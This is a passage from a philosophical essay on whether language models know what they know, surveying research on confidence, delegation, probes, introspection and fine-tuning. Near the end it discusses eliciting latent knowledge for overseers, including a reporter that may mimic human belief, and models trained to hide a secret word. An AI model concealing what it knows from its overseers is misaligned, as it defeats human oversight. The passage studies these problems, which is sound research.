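P(True) is still about the world, since whether Monroe was the third president doesn't depend on the model. Kadavath and colleagues therefore also studied *P(IK)*, the probability that "I know". They had a model answer each of many trivia questions 30 times, and trained it to predict from the question alone what share of its answers would be right.

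On new trivia questions, P(IK) had an AUROC of 0.86. AUROC here is the chance that a question the model can answer gets a higher score than one it can't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Without further training, P(IK) reached 0.93 on arithmetic but only 0.69 on programming and 0.61 on completing stories. It was also often badly calibrated on these new tasks, usually too low.

P(IK) measures how often a model is right, which isn't quite the same as what it knows. The researcher Owain Evans pointed out that a model asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 would be right about three times in four by picking at random. P(IK) might also reflect how hard a question is for everyone. To check this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability trained on different text. Each model was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's. General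 difficulty can't explain that difference, but the evidence that the models had learned something specific to themselves was modest.

### Asking for confidence and reading probabilities

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, warns that a model's stated confidence and its *token probabilities*, the probabilities it gives to the words of its answer, "do not measure the same thing". It adds that models are mostly overconfident when they state their confidence in words.

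Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, show how much a model's apparent confidence depends on how it is measured. They asked five small open models questions from four collections, and had each model give its best guess and the probability that the guess was correct. They then placed the same answers after different prompts and measured the probability the model gave to those words each time.

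After a bare question, this probability barely separated right answers from wrong ones, with an average AUROC of 0.57. After the prompt that had originally produced the answers, the average AUROC was 0.76. The models' stated confidence scored 0.70, so which measure looked better depended on the prompt. The better measure clearly changed in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. Most of the difference came from the wording of the instructions. When the models only had to pick a lettered option, changing the prompt never changed which measure had the higher AUROC.

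A likely reason is that the probability of a word depends on more than whether it is true. A chatbot given only a question may reply in a full sentence, so the probability that its next word is "Bamako" can be low even if it has full confidence that Bamako is the capital of Mali.

Questions with several right answers produce a similar effect. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) reports that models become more accurate as the number of right answers grows, but most measures of their confidence fall. A model asked for any city in Mali might divide its probability between Bamako, Timbuktu and Gao, all of which are correct. These confidence measures partly reflect whether the model favors one answer, which usually goes with being right, but not when several answers are correct.

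When Kim and Kang supplied the answers themselves, stated confidence in a right answer was on average only 0.056 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than in a plausible wrong one, and in 22% of pairs it was lower. Confidence in a correct answer was also 0.11 higher when the answer appeared in its standard form instead of an accepted alternative. Kim and Kang also cite *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026), which reports that a chat model is more confident in an answer it gave itself than in the same answer when the user gives it.

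How well calibrated a model's reports are can also depend on whether they concern the question as a whole or the particular answer it gave. In *CritiCal* (2025), uncertainty about the question was better calibrated for open-ended questions, while confidence in the answer was better calibrated for multiple-choice questions, perhaps because the model could eliminate some of the options.

The simplest format is "Do you know the answer?" *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) gives examples in which a model's reply to this question conflicts with its response when asked for the answer directly. One model correctly answered that the brown, fibrous kind of coal is lignite, but said no when asked whether it knew. In another case, the model said it didn't know when asked directly, but gave a detailed wrong answer when the question began with "Do you know".

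The lignite case resembles that of Jean, the history student who knows a date but can't tell that he does. If the model knew the answer, the case is a counterexample to occurrent KK, at least for models. But the model may have guessed correctly. The Spanish version of the prompt also allows a "yes" only if the model knows the answer *and is sure of it*, so a "no" may reflect caution. The other case looks more like a habit of hedging that only some wordings trigger.

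### What stated confidence predicts

In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) questions whether a model's stated confidence is an estimate of how likely it is to be right. The experiments at Google DeepMind covered eight models, including Gemma 4, an open model released in 2026. Each model answered a question and rated its confidence. It was told only afterwards that it could either give its answer to a user or say "I don't know".

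The ratings predicted this choice much better than they predicted whether the answer was correct, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average over 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating scale. Token probabilities predicted both about equally well.

Kumaran also examined the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could not account for. In the models that answered without reasoning first, this remainder predicted whether the model would stand by its answer, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but was no better than chance at predicting whether the answer was right.

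A model's stated confidence therefore seems to partly reflect how ready it is to commit to an answer. A model can report this readiness accurately without knowing that it knows the answer, just as a stubborn person can correctly report that she won't change her mind without knowing that she is right. In an extreme case, Gemma 4 gave its confidence as 100 for over 98% of its answers on one set of questions, though it got most of the questions wrong.

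The models did have some information about their own mistakes, since in every test they declined to answer more often when they had been wrong, by 3 to 26 percentage points. Stated confidence was more useful in models that reasoned before answering. In four of the seven available comparisons, it separated right from wrong answers better than token probabilities did. When a model has worked through a problem, much of its uncertainty may lie in the reasoning, and the probability of the final word doesn't reflect it. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) adds that in four models, stated confidence and token probabilities each helped predict abstention even when the other was already available.

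### The Delegate Game

Psychologists can't ask a monkey how confident it is, so they let it skip difficult trials and see which ones it skips. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) adapts this method to language models. In the *Delegate Game*, a model first sees how a teammate did on 50 questions. It then answers each new question or hands it to the teammate, aiming to maximize the team's score. A model that can tell what it knows should answer the questions it finds easy and delegate the hard ones.

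Ackerman tested 17 models from 2024 and 2025 on science and general-knowledge questions that they had already answered without a teammate. Ackerman controlled for visible signs of difficulty, such as a question's length and topic. The highest correlation between delegating a question and having got it wrong was about 0.3, where 1 would mean that a model delegated exactly the questions it had got wrong. The highest correlation between delegating a question and the model's original uncertainty between the answer options was nearly 0.5. Newer models generally did better, so current ones may well do better still.

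These numbers are modest, partly because of the models' habits in delegating. Some models hardly ever delegated, even to a teammate who had answered every example correctly, and OpenAI's models were nearly always too reluctant to delegate. Several models delegated more often when the answer was a number, although they were better than average at those questions, so they were using a cue unrelated to what they knew. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet helped its team beat both its own score and its teammate's, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two question sets.

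*Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the same project, compared question formats more closely. Eight of 11 models improved their scores by delegating on multiple-choice science questions, but only two did so on short-answer factual questions. To test whether the subject or the format explained the difference, the researchers made a short-answer version of the science questions and a multiple-choice version of the factual ones. The format mattered more. Several models that had failed on the factual questions succeeded once they could see answer options, and performance on the science questions got worse without options.

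A model's score in the game depends partly on how willing it is to delegate and whether it repeats its earlier answer, so these results don't show that models can assess their knowledge only when they see the possible answers. When the researchers instead measured how closely delegation matched earlier mistakes, most models showed some ability to assess their knowledge on all four sets of questions, and the formats differed much less. In the later study of 17 models, Ackerman found no significant difference between formats or between factual and scientific questions. So changing the format can greatly affect how well a model *acts* on its self-assessment while barely affecting the self-assessment itself.

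Ackerman also asked some of the models to state their confidence on the same questions. Stated confidence was more closely related to visible signs of difficulty than their choices in the game were and, in most cases, less closely related to the model's own uncertainty. This favours the game as a test of whether models can assess what they know. In a version where the model first had only to decide whether to answer, the link between its choices and its uncertainty was weaker but generally still there. This counts against the objection that the model might delegate less when an answer comes easily only because producing an answer competes with delegating, and not because it has assessed anything.

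Presenting the work at ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference, Ackerman acknowledged that developers might also have taught models which questions they are good at. A model that has learned "I'm bad at chemistry" has some information about itself, but that information is too general to show which chemistry questions it can answer.

Information about whether a model is right is useful, whatever its source. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) measures how much of this information a model's confidence provides. Models that scored higher gained more accuracy by answering only the half of the questions on which they were most confident. The rank correlation between score and accuracy gain was 0.80.

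### Signals inside the model

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of self-assessment in the activations of Google's Gemma 2 models. They counted a basketball player, film, city or song as "known" if the model got at least two facts about it right, and "unknown" if it got every fact wrong. They then broke the activations down into simpler components, called features, and found some that were active almost only for known names and others almost only for unknown ones. For example, "Michael Jordan" activated a feature for known names, while "Michael Joordan" activated one for unknown names.

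The researchers also changed the strength of these features while the model was running. The model normally declined to answer when asked about Wilson Brown, a player they had made up. When they strengthened the feature for known names, the model invented facts about him. Strengthening the feature for unknown names made the smallest model refuse nearly every question about unfamiliar names, and even one about a famous player. The effects were weaker in larger models.

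These experiments show that the features help cause refusals. But the features respond to names, and a model can recognize a name without knowing a particular fact about the person.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, tested cases in which a familiar association leads a model to a wrong answer. For example, a model may say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, rather than Honolulu, because "Obama" and "Chicago" so often appear together. Cheang and colleagues call this an *associated* error, because it comes from something the model has learned about Obama. In an *unassociated* error, the model has nothing relevant to draw on, and might say that an obscure person was born in Portland.

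To separate the two kinds of error, they blocked the flow of information from the name to the end of the prompt. If this changed the model's prediction more than it did for a typical correct answer, they counted the error as associated. They then trained probes to tell correct answers from errors. The table gives results for Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

| Signal | AUROC, unassociated errors | AUROC, associated errors |
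|---|---|---|
| Probes on activations | 0.91–0.93 | 0.58–0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views for the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

So the activations show whether the model is recalling something, but reveal little about whether what it recalls is true. This is partly a result of the method, which sorts errors by how much they resemble correct answers in one respect. But associated errors also resembled correct answers in other parts of the model's processing, which the sorting didn't guarantee.

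In the last row, the number of people who visit a Wikipedia page predicted the model's mistakes about as well as the model's own probabilities did, even though page visits don't measure anything inside the model. At least for these questions, the probabilities could merely correlate with knowledge.

Training the model to decline didn't solve the problem. After the researchers trained it to refuse questions that led to unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new questions of that kind, but also 29.5% of the questions it could answer. When they trained it to refuse questions that led to associated errors instead, it refused only 33% of questions of that kind.

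We should expect this pattern from a model that tries to follow KNOW, the rule "If *p*, believe that you know *p*." The rule keeps the model from reporting knowledge when it has no answer, but not when it has learned a wrong one.

Other work has found something closer to a judgment about a particular answer. According to *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), models assess an answer while producing it, without being asked to, and use that assessment if someone later asks for one. The assessment contains information that the token probabilities lack, and seems to reflect how well the answer fits the question. But when Kumaran applied a probe to Gemma 4's activations just after the answer, it predicted whether the model would later stand by its answer with an AUROC of about 0.94, and whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66. The model seems to evaluate its answer,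 but the evaluation is only loosely related to whether the answer is correct.

### Knowing how much one knows

A person can also know roughly how much she knows about a subject. Prato, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?*, tested whether language models can too. They trained models on the diaries of thousands of fictional people, each of whom had written one to eight numbered entries, and then asked the models to recall all of a person's entries in order. A model succeeded only if it reproduced every entry correctly and then stopped.

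The smaller models tended to recall a random number of entries. With enough size and training data, models from all three families tested learned to recall the right number. One small model, OPT-125M, gave perfect answers 92% of the time after training on 32,000 diaries. The task was easier when all of a person's entries were in a single document.

Prato and colleagues' conclusion that such models know how much they know seems too strong, because the researchers trained the models on thousands of examples of this task and never asked them how many entries they knew. Someone who can recite a poem and stop at the end may not know how many lines it has.

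One of their own comparisons supports this doubt. They also trained a version of OPT-125M from scratch on only diaries and lists of diary entries, and it still gave perfect answers 82% of the time. It is hard to see how such a model could have a concept of knowledge, so its success is better evidence of complete first-order recall than of second-order knowledge.

### Whether models have privileged access to themselves

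Cheang and colleagues' page-view result suggests that an outsider could sometimes predict a model's mistakes as well as the model could. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, use this comparison between a model and an outsider as the test of introspection. They ask a model whether it wrote a sentence at a high or low "temperature", the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words, then show another model the same prompt and sentence and ask it the same question. On their view, the first model has privileged access to its own state only if it does better than the second.

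Some models seem to pass tests of this kind. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) discusses an experiment by Felix Binder and colleagues in which models trained to predict their own behaviour did better than other models trained to predict it. But *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* mentions a rival explanation, that models are good at predicting any model that resembles them, and each model most resembles itself. It holds that models have special access to the concepts they have learned, but that these results don't show that they are aware of their own processing.

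*Can LLMs Introspect?* adds a second requirement, that the model must monitor the process it reports on. It describes models that researchers had trained to make choices using randomly chosen weights, such as a large weight on one feature of a product and a small weight on another. The models' reports of these weights correlated at about 0.5 with the weights behind their choices, while models without the training did no better than chance. But the training may have stored a fact about the model's preferences, which the model later recalled like any other fact.

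Ackerman's *Second Chance Game* tests whether models can anticipate their own answers. The researcher tells a model that its earlier answer to a question was wrong, without showing it the answer, and asks for a different one. To succeed, the model must work out what it would have said and avoid it. Many models changed their answers more often than when the prompt said only that the earlier response had been lost, but even the best made at most about half the changes they should have. Only three models, all from OpenAI, showed this increase on both question sets in a way that Ackerman couldn't explain by a simpler strategy, such as answering more randomly.

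*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) reasonably concludes that accurate behaviour alone often can't establish introspection, and that researchers also need evidence about the mechanism. Unlike introspection, second-order knowledge doesn't require privileged access. A teacher who marks a pupil's exam can know that the pupil knows the capital of Mali, and the pupil could use the same marks to learn that she knows it. On the transparency account, she could also find this out by thinking about Mali, without looking inward. So a model without privileged access could still know that it knows something, provided its method was reliable enough.

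### What each way of asking supports

| Way of asking | Main result | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| True or false, about its own answer (Kadavath and colleagues) | Better when the model sees several of its own answers | Information about whether the answer is right |
| Trained prediction of success, P(IK) (Kadavath and colleagues) | AUROC of 0.86 on trivia, 0.61–0.93 on new tasks | Some second-order information, mixed with general difficulty |
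| "Do you know?" (*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*) | Can conflict with the model's reply to the direct question | Little, unless other wordings agree |
| Stated confidence (Kumaran) | Predicts commitment better than correctness, by 0.16 | Readiness to stand by an answer |
| Token probabilities (Kim and Kang) | AUROC of 0.57 or 0.76 for the same answers | A correlate of being right, under that prompt |
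| Delegating (Ackerman) | Correlation of up to 0.3 with being right | Limited use of second-order information |
| Features for familiar names (Ferrando and colleagues) | Changing them causes or prevents refusals | Recognition of the subject |
| Probes on activations (Cheang and colleagues) | Good on unassociated errors, poor on associated ones | Whether the model is recalling something |
| Recalling everything (Prato and colleagues) | 92% for one small model | Complete first-order recall |

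Many of these models count as being in a position to know that they know if separating what they know from what they don't in one format is enough, but they fail if they must succeed in every format. The one-format test is a weak standard at these levels of discrimination. With an AUROC of 0.76, a wrong answer gets a higher score than a right one about a quarter of the time. Even at 0.86, P(IK) ranks about one pair of questions in seven in the wrong order. Nobody would ordinarily say that a person who made mistakes that often knew which of her answers were right, although she might still know it about the easy ones.

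## Whether better elicitation reveals second-order knowledge or creates it

Better questions can make a language model's reports about its own knowledge much more accurate. Perhaps the model was already in a position to know what it knew, and the earlier questions failed to bring this out. Or perhaps the new questions taught it something. The same uncertainty arises with people, and the best-known example comes from Plato.

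### Socrates and the square

In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates asks an enslaved boy who has never studied geometry how to draw a square with twice the area of one whose sides are two feet long. The boy suggests doubling the sides. With Socrates' help he sees that this gives a square four times as large, and that three-foot sides don't work either. He then admits he doesn't know. Socrates draws the square's diagonal and asks more questions, and the boy agrees that a square built on the diagonal has twice the area. Socrates says he has only asked questions, so the boy must have recollected something his soul already knew.

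The usual objection is that Socrates' questions are leading, since he thinks of the diagonal himself. That seems right, but it applies less to the first half of the conversation. The boy starts out believing that he knows the answer, and counting squares, which he could already do, shows him that he doesn't. So it is more plausible that Socrates drew out the boy's knowledge of his own ignorance than that he drew out the geometry.

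Socrates also admits that the boy's new opinions are still like a dream, and that the boy would have to answer the same questions many times and in many ways before he had knowledge. A correct answer to a well-chosen question may therefore fall short of knowledge, whether the question revealed the answer or created it.

### Beliefs and dispositions to believe

In 1994 Robert Audi distinguished *dispositional beliefs* from *dispositions to believe*. A woman who learned years ago that Bamako is the capital of Mali has a dispositional belief, which she holds even while asleep and recalls when the question comes up. She has probably never considered whether Bamako is the capital of Peru. If someone asked, she would at once believe that it isn't, but beforehand she may only have been disposed to believe it.

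The line between revealing second-order knowledge and creating it isn't sharp. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief*, people may already implicitly believe whatever they can quickly derive from their stored beliefs, and quickness is a matter of degree. Memory blurs the line further. *Eliminating the Problem of Stored Beliefs* (Frise 2018) points out that psychologists now think memory keeps fragments and rebuilds the content when cued, and the cue can add to what is remembered. A leading question can put false details into a memory, while asking a witness to picture the scene can bring back information that seemed lost.

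Audi's distinction matters because positional KK doesn't require a second-order belief. The woman who has never asked herself whether she knows the capital of Mali may have only a disposition to believe that she does. A question may prompt her to form the belief, but if positional KK is true, she was already in a position to know that she knows the capital. So a method of elicitation may create a second-order belief, as long as it doesn't also put the subject in a position to know by giving her something she needed and lacked.

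### When the test changes the result

Philosophers who study dispositions have found a problem with defining them by what would happen in a test, because the test itself might create or remove the disposition. The same problem affects the claim that someone was in a position to know whatever she would know if asked in the right way. In 1994 C. B. Martin imagined a device, the electro-fink, attached to a dead wire. It detects when something is about to touch the wire and instantly makes the wire live. Anyone who touched the wire would get a shock, even though it isn't live now. The device can also work in reverse, switching off a live wire whenever something touches it. Philosophers call a disposition *finkish* if testing for it would create or remove it in this way.

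Questions can have the same effect. In Das and Salow's example, someone who remembers that Germany won the 2014 World Cup may lose that knowledge when asked whether he has it. A question can also create knowledge. Suppose someone asks a girl whether she knows what 17 times 24 is. She works it out and says yes, it's 408. Her answer is true when she gives it, but she didn't know the product before the question.

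David Lewis proposed a repair in 1997. On his account, roughly, a glass is fragile if it has some property of its own that would make it break when struck, provided it kept the property for long enough. The dead wire has no such property. Likewise, a correct judgement shows that a subject was already in a position to know only if a state she was in beforehand helps to explain why she got it right.

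### Four criteria

These cases suggest four criteria for saying that a method of elicitation *realizes* second-order knowledge that a model was already in a position to have:

- The method gives the model no information about which items it knows. Socrates' diagonal fails the matching test for geometry.
- It works on items unlike those the researchers used to build it. Socrates says that the boy could do the same with the rest of geometry, but he never checks.
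- The model's own states explain its success, as Lewis's repair requires.
- The model itself ends up with the judgement. If only Socrates had learned what the boy knew, the boy would have had no more second-order knowledge than before.

The two readings of "in a position to know" also need adapting for models. We can treat a model's evidence as what its weights store plus the text of the query. On the conservative reading, this evidence is fixed. On the liberal reading, the model can add to it by reasoning, but no one else can. On either reading, the model's judgement must also be reliable enough to count as knowledge.

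### Answers that models rank first but never give

The clearest evidence that models have information they don't express concerns first-order knowledge. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested three open models on about 1,700 questions about authors, spouses, record labels and manufacturers. They had each model produce 1,000 answers to every question and added the correct answer if it was missing. They then compared several methods of scoring the answers. For each method, they defined how well a model knows a fact as the share of right–wrong answer pairs in which the right answer scores higher.

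One question was which company makes the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. The six answers scored for Google's Gemma 2 included two correct ones, "Volvo", which the model had produced, and "Volvo Buses", which the researchers had added. Matching each of these with each of the four wrong answers gives eight pairs. The probability of producing each answer ranked the correct answer higher in only three pairs, because the model strongly favoured "BMW". P(True), the measure that Kadavath and colleagues used, got five right. A probe on the model's activations got all eight right, although the model never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts.

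On average, the probe found 40% more knowledge than the best score based on the model's output probabilities. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it.

None of this is evidence of second-order knowledge. The probe estimates how likely it is that Volvo Buses makes the B58, not how likely it is that the model knows this. The probe also ranked "Volvo Buses" first without rating it as likely to be correct. It gave that answer a probability of only 0.465, so anyone who relied on the probe would have picked the right answer without much confidence.

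### Rewording and worked examples

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, show how information can get lost at the last step before an answer. They asked models whether a conclusion followed from some premises. The smallest model said yes all 1,200 times, although half of the conclusions didn't follow, because it always scored "yes" above "no". But the gap between the two scores was usually bigger when the conclusion did follow, and its size separated conclusions that followed from those that didn't with an AUROC of 0.89.

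This too is a first-order task, but a model that says yes whenever someone asks whether it knows something might have the same fault. Rewording can sometimes correct it. Across 90 combinations of model, wording, answer labels and option order, accuracy closely followed the distance between the typical lead and the threshold where the answer changes from yes to no. The model's ranking of the conclusions varied much less.

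Neutral rewording therefore looks like realization on both readings, because it adds no evidence and requires no further reasoning. Researchers do add a little information if they pick the wording that scores best on questions they have already marked. But each model had only 18 of these prompts, and choosing one of 18 conveys less information than the answers to five yes-or-no questions, which is too little to specify which of 1,200 conclusions follow. If researchers instead chose a new wording for every question, their choices could reveal all the answers.

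Worked examples mostly moved the threshold too. Giving the smallest model four examples raised its accuracy from 50% to about 81% but left its ranking of the conclusions largely unchanged. Villuri and colleagues got the same improvement by adjusting the threshold directly, using only the fact that half of the conclusions followed.

It is doubtful that this counts as realization on the conservative reading. A teacher who can rank essays from best to worst doesn't know which ones pass until someone tells her the pass mark. The model may likewise have had a good ranking but no way to tell where to draw the line, in which case the examples supplied something it needed. The liberal reading doesn't allow outside help either, but the model didn't need it, since it got 90% right without any examples when it could reason before answering.

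A further risk with second-order questions is that examples in which the model knows some capitals but not some dates also teach it which kinds of question to say yes to.

### Reasoning and repeated sampling

The conservative reading excludes reasoning before answering, but the liberal reading allows it. A model that has to answer in one word is like a person who dies before she can draw a conclusion. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne note that such a person was still in a position to know the conclusion, given her general mental powers. If the model would have recognized its knowledge after a paragraph of reasoning, the one-word limit seems a poor reason to deny that it was in a position to do so.

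But in arithmetic or logic, reasoning can produce the knowledge that the model then reports having, as the example of the girl who multiplied 17 by 24 shows. In the logic task, reasoning helped more than any change of threshold could, which suggests that the model was reaching new verdicts and not just expressing ones it had already reached. Positional KK is about what the model knew before it reasoned. A fair test would therefore use facts such as capitals, which reasoning alone can't supply, or would first check that the model can answer without reasoning.

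Repeated sampling means having a model answer the same question many times and treating agreement as a sign of knowledge. Usually a researcher or another program compares the answers, so the model doesn't judge whether it knows. It can make that judgement if it sees its own earlier answers, as in one of Kadavath and colleagues' experiments. The conservative reading excludes those answers because they are new evidence, but the liberal reading can allow them if the model could have produced and compared them in its own reasoning, much as a person tries several times to recall a name.

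Agreement among a model's sampled answers is also a weak guide to whether they are right. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) sampled ten answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning. The resulting confidence scores could be well calibrated but were very poor at separating right answers from wrong ones. They also depended on the sampling settings, since a model at the least random setting gives the same answer every time and would always count as certain. And sampling misses an answer like "Volvo Buses".

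### Training on graded answers

Kapoor and colleagues state their main result in their title, "Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know". They studied models that are now old, such as LLaMA-2 and Mistral 7B. On open-ended questions, asking the models for their confidence worked badly. Even the best model asked this way separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the weakest model fine-tuned on its own answers, marked right or wrong. Fine-tuning on about 1,000 marked answers was enough to beat the simpler methods.

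Teaching a model to report what it doesn't know might give it information about itself, or only teach it to express information it already has. A model trained on classical Chinese may have lacked only the ability to express it. According to *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026), the model's perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is for the model, was 2.39 times as high for invented historical events as for real ones. But its answers didn't express corresponding uncertainty. It used more expressions of doubt when it knew the answer, because such expressions are a matter of style in classical texts.

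Kapoor and colleagues' fine-tuning seems to have taught the models more than how to express what they already knew. On open-ended questions, a probe on the original model's activations did worse than fine-tuning, so the original model apparently didn't hold all the information in a readily usable form. The models could also learn which topics they were bad at. To measure this, the researchers replaced the answers in the training data with wrong ones but kept the original marks, so that only the questions could help predict the marks. Models trained this way did about as well as the probe, but clearly worse than models trained on their real answers.

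The fine-tuned models generalized to new kinds of questions. They did about as well on social science as on other subjects, although the training data contained almost no social science, and they still did well when the format changed between multiple-choice and open-ended questions.

The third criterion, that the model's own states explain its success, is harder to meet. Mistral 7B learned to predict the correctness of LLaMA-2 7B's answers better than LLaMA-2 7B did. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-72B was also better than Llama3-70B at judging Llama's answers.

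Such comparisons can mislead, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) found that models agreed in this way on about 80% of factual questions, so it also compared probes on only the questions that one model got right and another got wrong. On the factual questions in this set, a probe on a model's own activations predicted its success about 5% better than a probe on another model's activations. On the mathematical ones, it had no advantage. So models seem to hold some information about their own memory that outsiders lack, but it explains only a small part of why these predictions succeed.

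Training can also change what it is supposed to reveal. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour in tests. The models got better at predicting the recorded behaviour, but the training also changed that behaviour, so their predictions partly described how they behaved before training. The improvement didn't carry over broadly to other kinds of behaviour. This is close to a finkish case, although it concerns habits rather than knowledge of facts.

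But some evidence suggests that elicitation reveals knowledge models already have. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that models' explanations of their own behaviour helped to predict it better than other models' explanations did. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes models that learned a habit in training and could then report it, though nobody had trained them to report it. For instance, a model trained on insecure code can say that its code is insecure. Wang and colleagues found that models could sometimes still report a learned habit when training had adjusted only a bias vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the activations. The ability to report the habit is unlikely to have come entirely from such a small change.

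On both readings, fine-tuning on graded answers still mostly creates second-order knowledge, because the grades give the model outside information about what it knows, which neither reading allows. The exception would be training that only taught a model to express a judgement it could already make, much as a child might learn to use the word "know". The 1,000 examples may have done some of this, but other models' predictions were also successful, which suggests that much of what the examples taught was which questions are hard. Kapoor and colleagues also used one set of weights to answer questions and another to judge the answers, so the model that gave the answers never acquired the judgement.

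### Probes and control tasks

Researchers train probes on graded examples too, so a probe might succeed because it has learned the task, not because the model's activations contain the answer. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed detecting this with *control tasks*, in which researchers give each word a random label and train the same kind of probe to predict the labels. The model can't have learned these labels, so the probe can succeed only by memorizing which word goes with which label. A probe that does well on the real task and badly on the control is probably reading information that was already in the activations.

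Because random labels don't rule out every other explanation, Villuri and colleagues also compared their probes with baselines that had less information. In the logic task, their probe scored an AUROC of 0.96, but a probe on the activations for the conclusion alone, without the premises, still scored 0.82. Many of the bad conclusions were implausible regardless of the premises. When good and bad conclusions used the same words with the roles swapped, the gap was much larger, with their probe at 0.92 and the conclusion-only probe at 0.59.

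Another of their tests is closer to second-order knowledge, and its results were less favorable to probes. Models wrote their own conclusions, and probes predicted which were correct. For one model, predictions from ten visible features of the text, such as its length and format, scored 0.95, while predictions from the activations scored 0.82. The models' failures were mostly fragments, which can be recognized from the text alone.

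*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reduces this problem by reading the activations early. About 48 words or word pieces into a model's reasoning, before the model had stated any answer, a probe predicted with an AUROC of 0.76 whether the eventual answer would be right. The test was fairly small, with 45 wrong answers out of 412.

Even a perfect probe wouldn't give the model second-order knowledge on either reading, because the researcher, not the model, ends up with the judgement. The probe's output could still be evidence that the model was in a position to have that knowledge. On Willard-Kyle's account, for instance, the test is whether the model would have second-order knowledge if it based a belief on the state that the probe reads. If nothing in the model could ever use that state, only an idealized account such as Smithies's would count the model as being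 in that position.

The table applies the four criteria to each method.

| Method | Gives no information about which items the model knows | Works on new items | Model's own states explain its success | Model ends up with the judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | Yes, if neutral | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| Worked examples | Only if they don't show which topics it knows | Mostly | Mostly | Yes |
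| Reasoning first | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless it works out the answer for the first time | Yes |
| Repeated sampling | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if it compares the answers itself |
| Fine-tuning on graded answers | No | Often | Partly | Only if the same model answers and judges |
| Probes | No, but the information goes to the probe | Often | Partly | No |

### Eliciting latent knowledge

For people who oversee AI systems, it may not matter whether a model knows what it knows, as long as they can find out what it knows. In 2021 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, called the problem of finding this out *eliciting latent knowledge*. In its main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault while its owners watch through a camera. A thief could tamper with the camera so that the diamond still seemed to be there, but the AI might represent that it was gone. To find out, the owners could train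 a *reporter*, a program that reads the AI's internal states and answers questions about the vault.

But the owners can check the reporter only when they can tell what happened without it. In those cases, a reporter that conveys what the AI knows gives the same answers as one that predicts what a person watching the camera would believe. The two differ only when the camera misleads people, which is when the owners need the reporter. So the second criterion is especially hard to meet here, because the most important items are unlike any that the owners can use for training.

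Researchers can study an easier version of the problem in which they know the answer. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes models trained to give hints about a secret word without stating it. To check that a model had learned its word, the researchers collected 1,000 responses and had another model rate how well each one fitted the word. Unlike the owners of the diamond, they can then tell whether an elicitation method finds the right answer.

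Suppose that a reporter or a probe works. Write K<sub>R</sub> for "the researcher knows" and K<sub>M</sub> for "the model knows". The researcher can then know that the model knows *p*:

K<sub>R</sub>K<sub>M</sub>*p*

It doesn't follow that the model knows that it knows *p*:

K<sub>M</sub>K<sub>M</sub>*p*

The probe's output goes to the researcher and doesn't change the model. Similarly, some people with face blindness show a skin response to familiar faces that they say they don't recognize. A doctor who measures this response can learn something about them that they can't tell her.

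### Model and probe as one system

Someone could reply that a model and its probe form a single system, and that this system does end up with the judgement. In 1998 Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a man with a failing memory who always relies on his notebook believes what is written in it even before he looks. A probe permanently connected to a model might equally count as part of the model's mind.

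The way language models work gives this reply some support. In the yes-or-no task, the model's choice depends on a weighted sum of its final activations, and a simple probe also computes a weighted sum of activations. It seems arbitrary to treat the first as part of the model because developers trained it, but exclude the second because researchers added it later. The definition of knowledge that Gekhman and colleagues use doesn't draw this boundary, since it makes knowledge relative to a method of scoring answers, and a probe is one such method.

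How the system uses the probe's output seems to matter more than when someone added the probe. When Gekhman and colleagues let their probe choose among each model's 1,000 answers, the probe affected what the system said, and average accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7%. A probe whose output only appears on a researcher's screen is more like the doctor's instrument than the notebook.

Even a connected probe doesn't show that positional KK was true of the original model. The model knew its facts before anyone attached the probe, so the principle requires that it was already in a position to know that it knew them. If the knower is now the model and probe together, it is a new knower, built using graded answers. The pair may satisfy the principle for the facts on which the probe is reliable, but the original model satisfied it only if it could have reached the same judgements without the probe.
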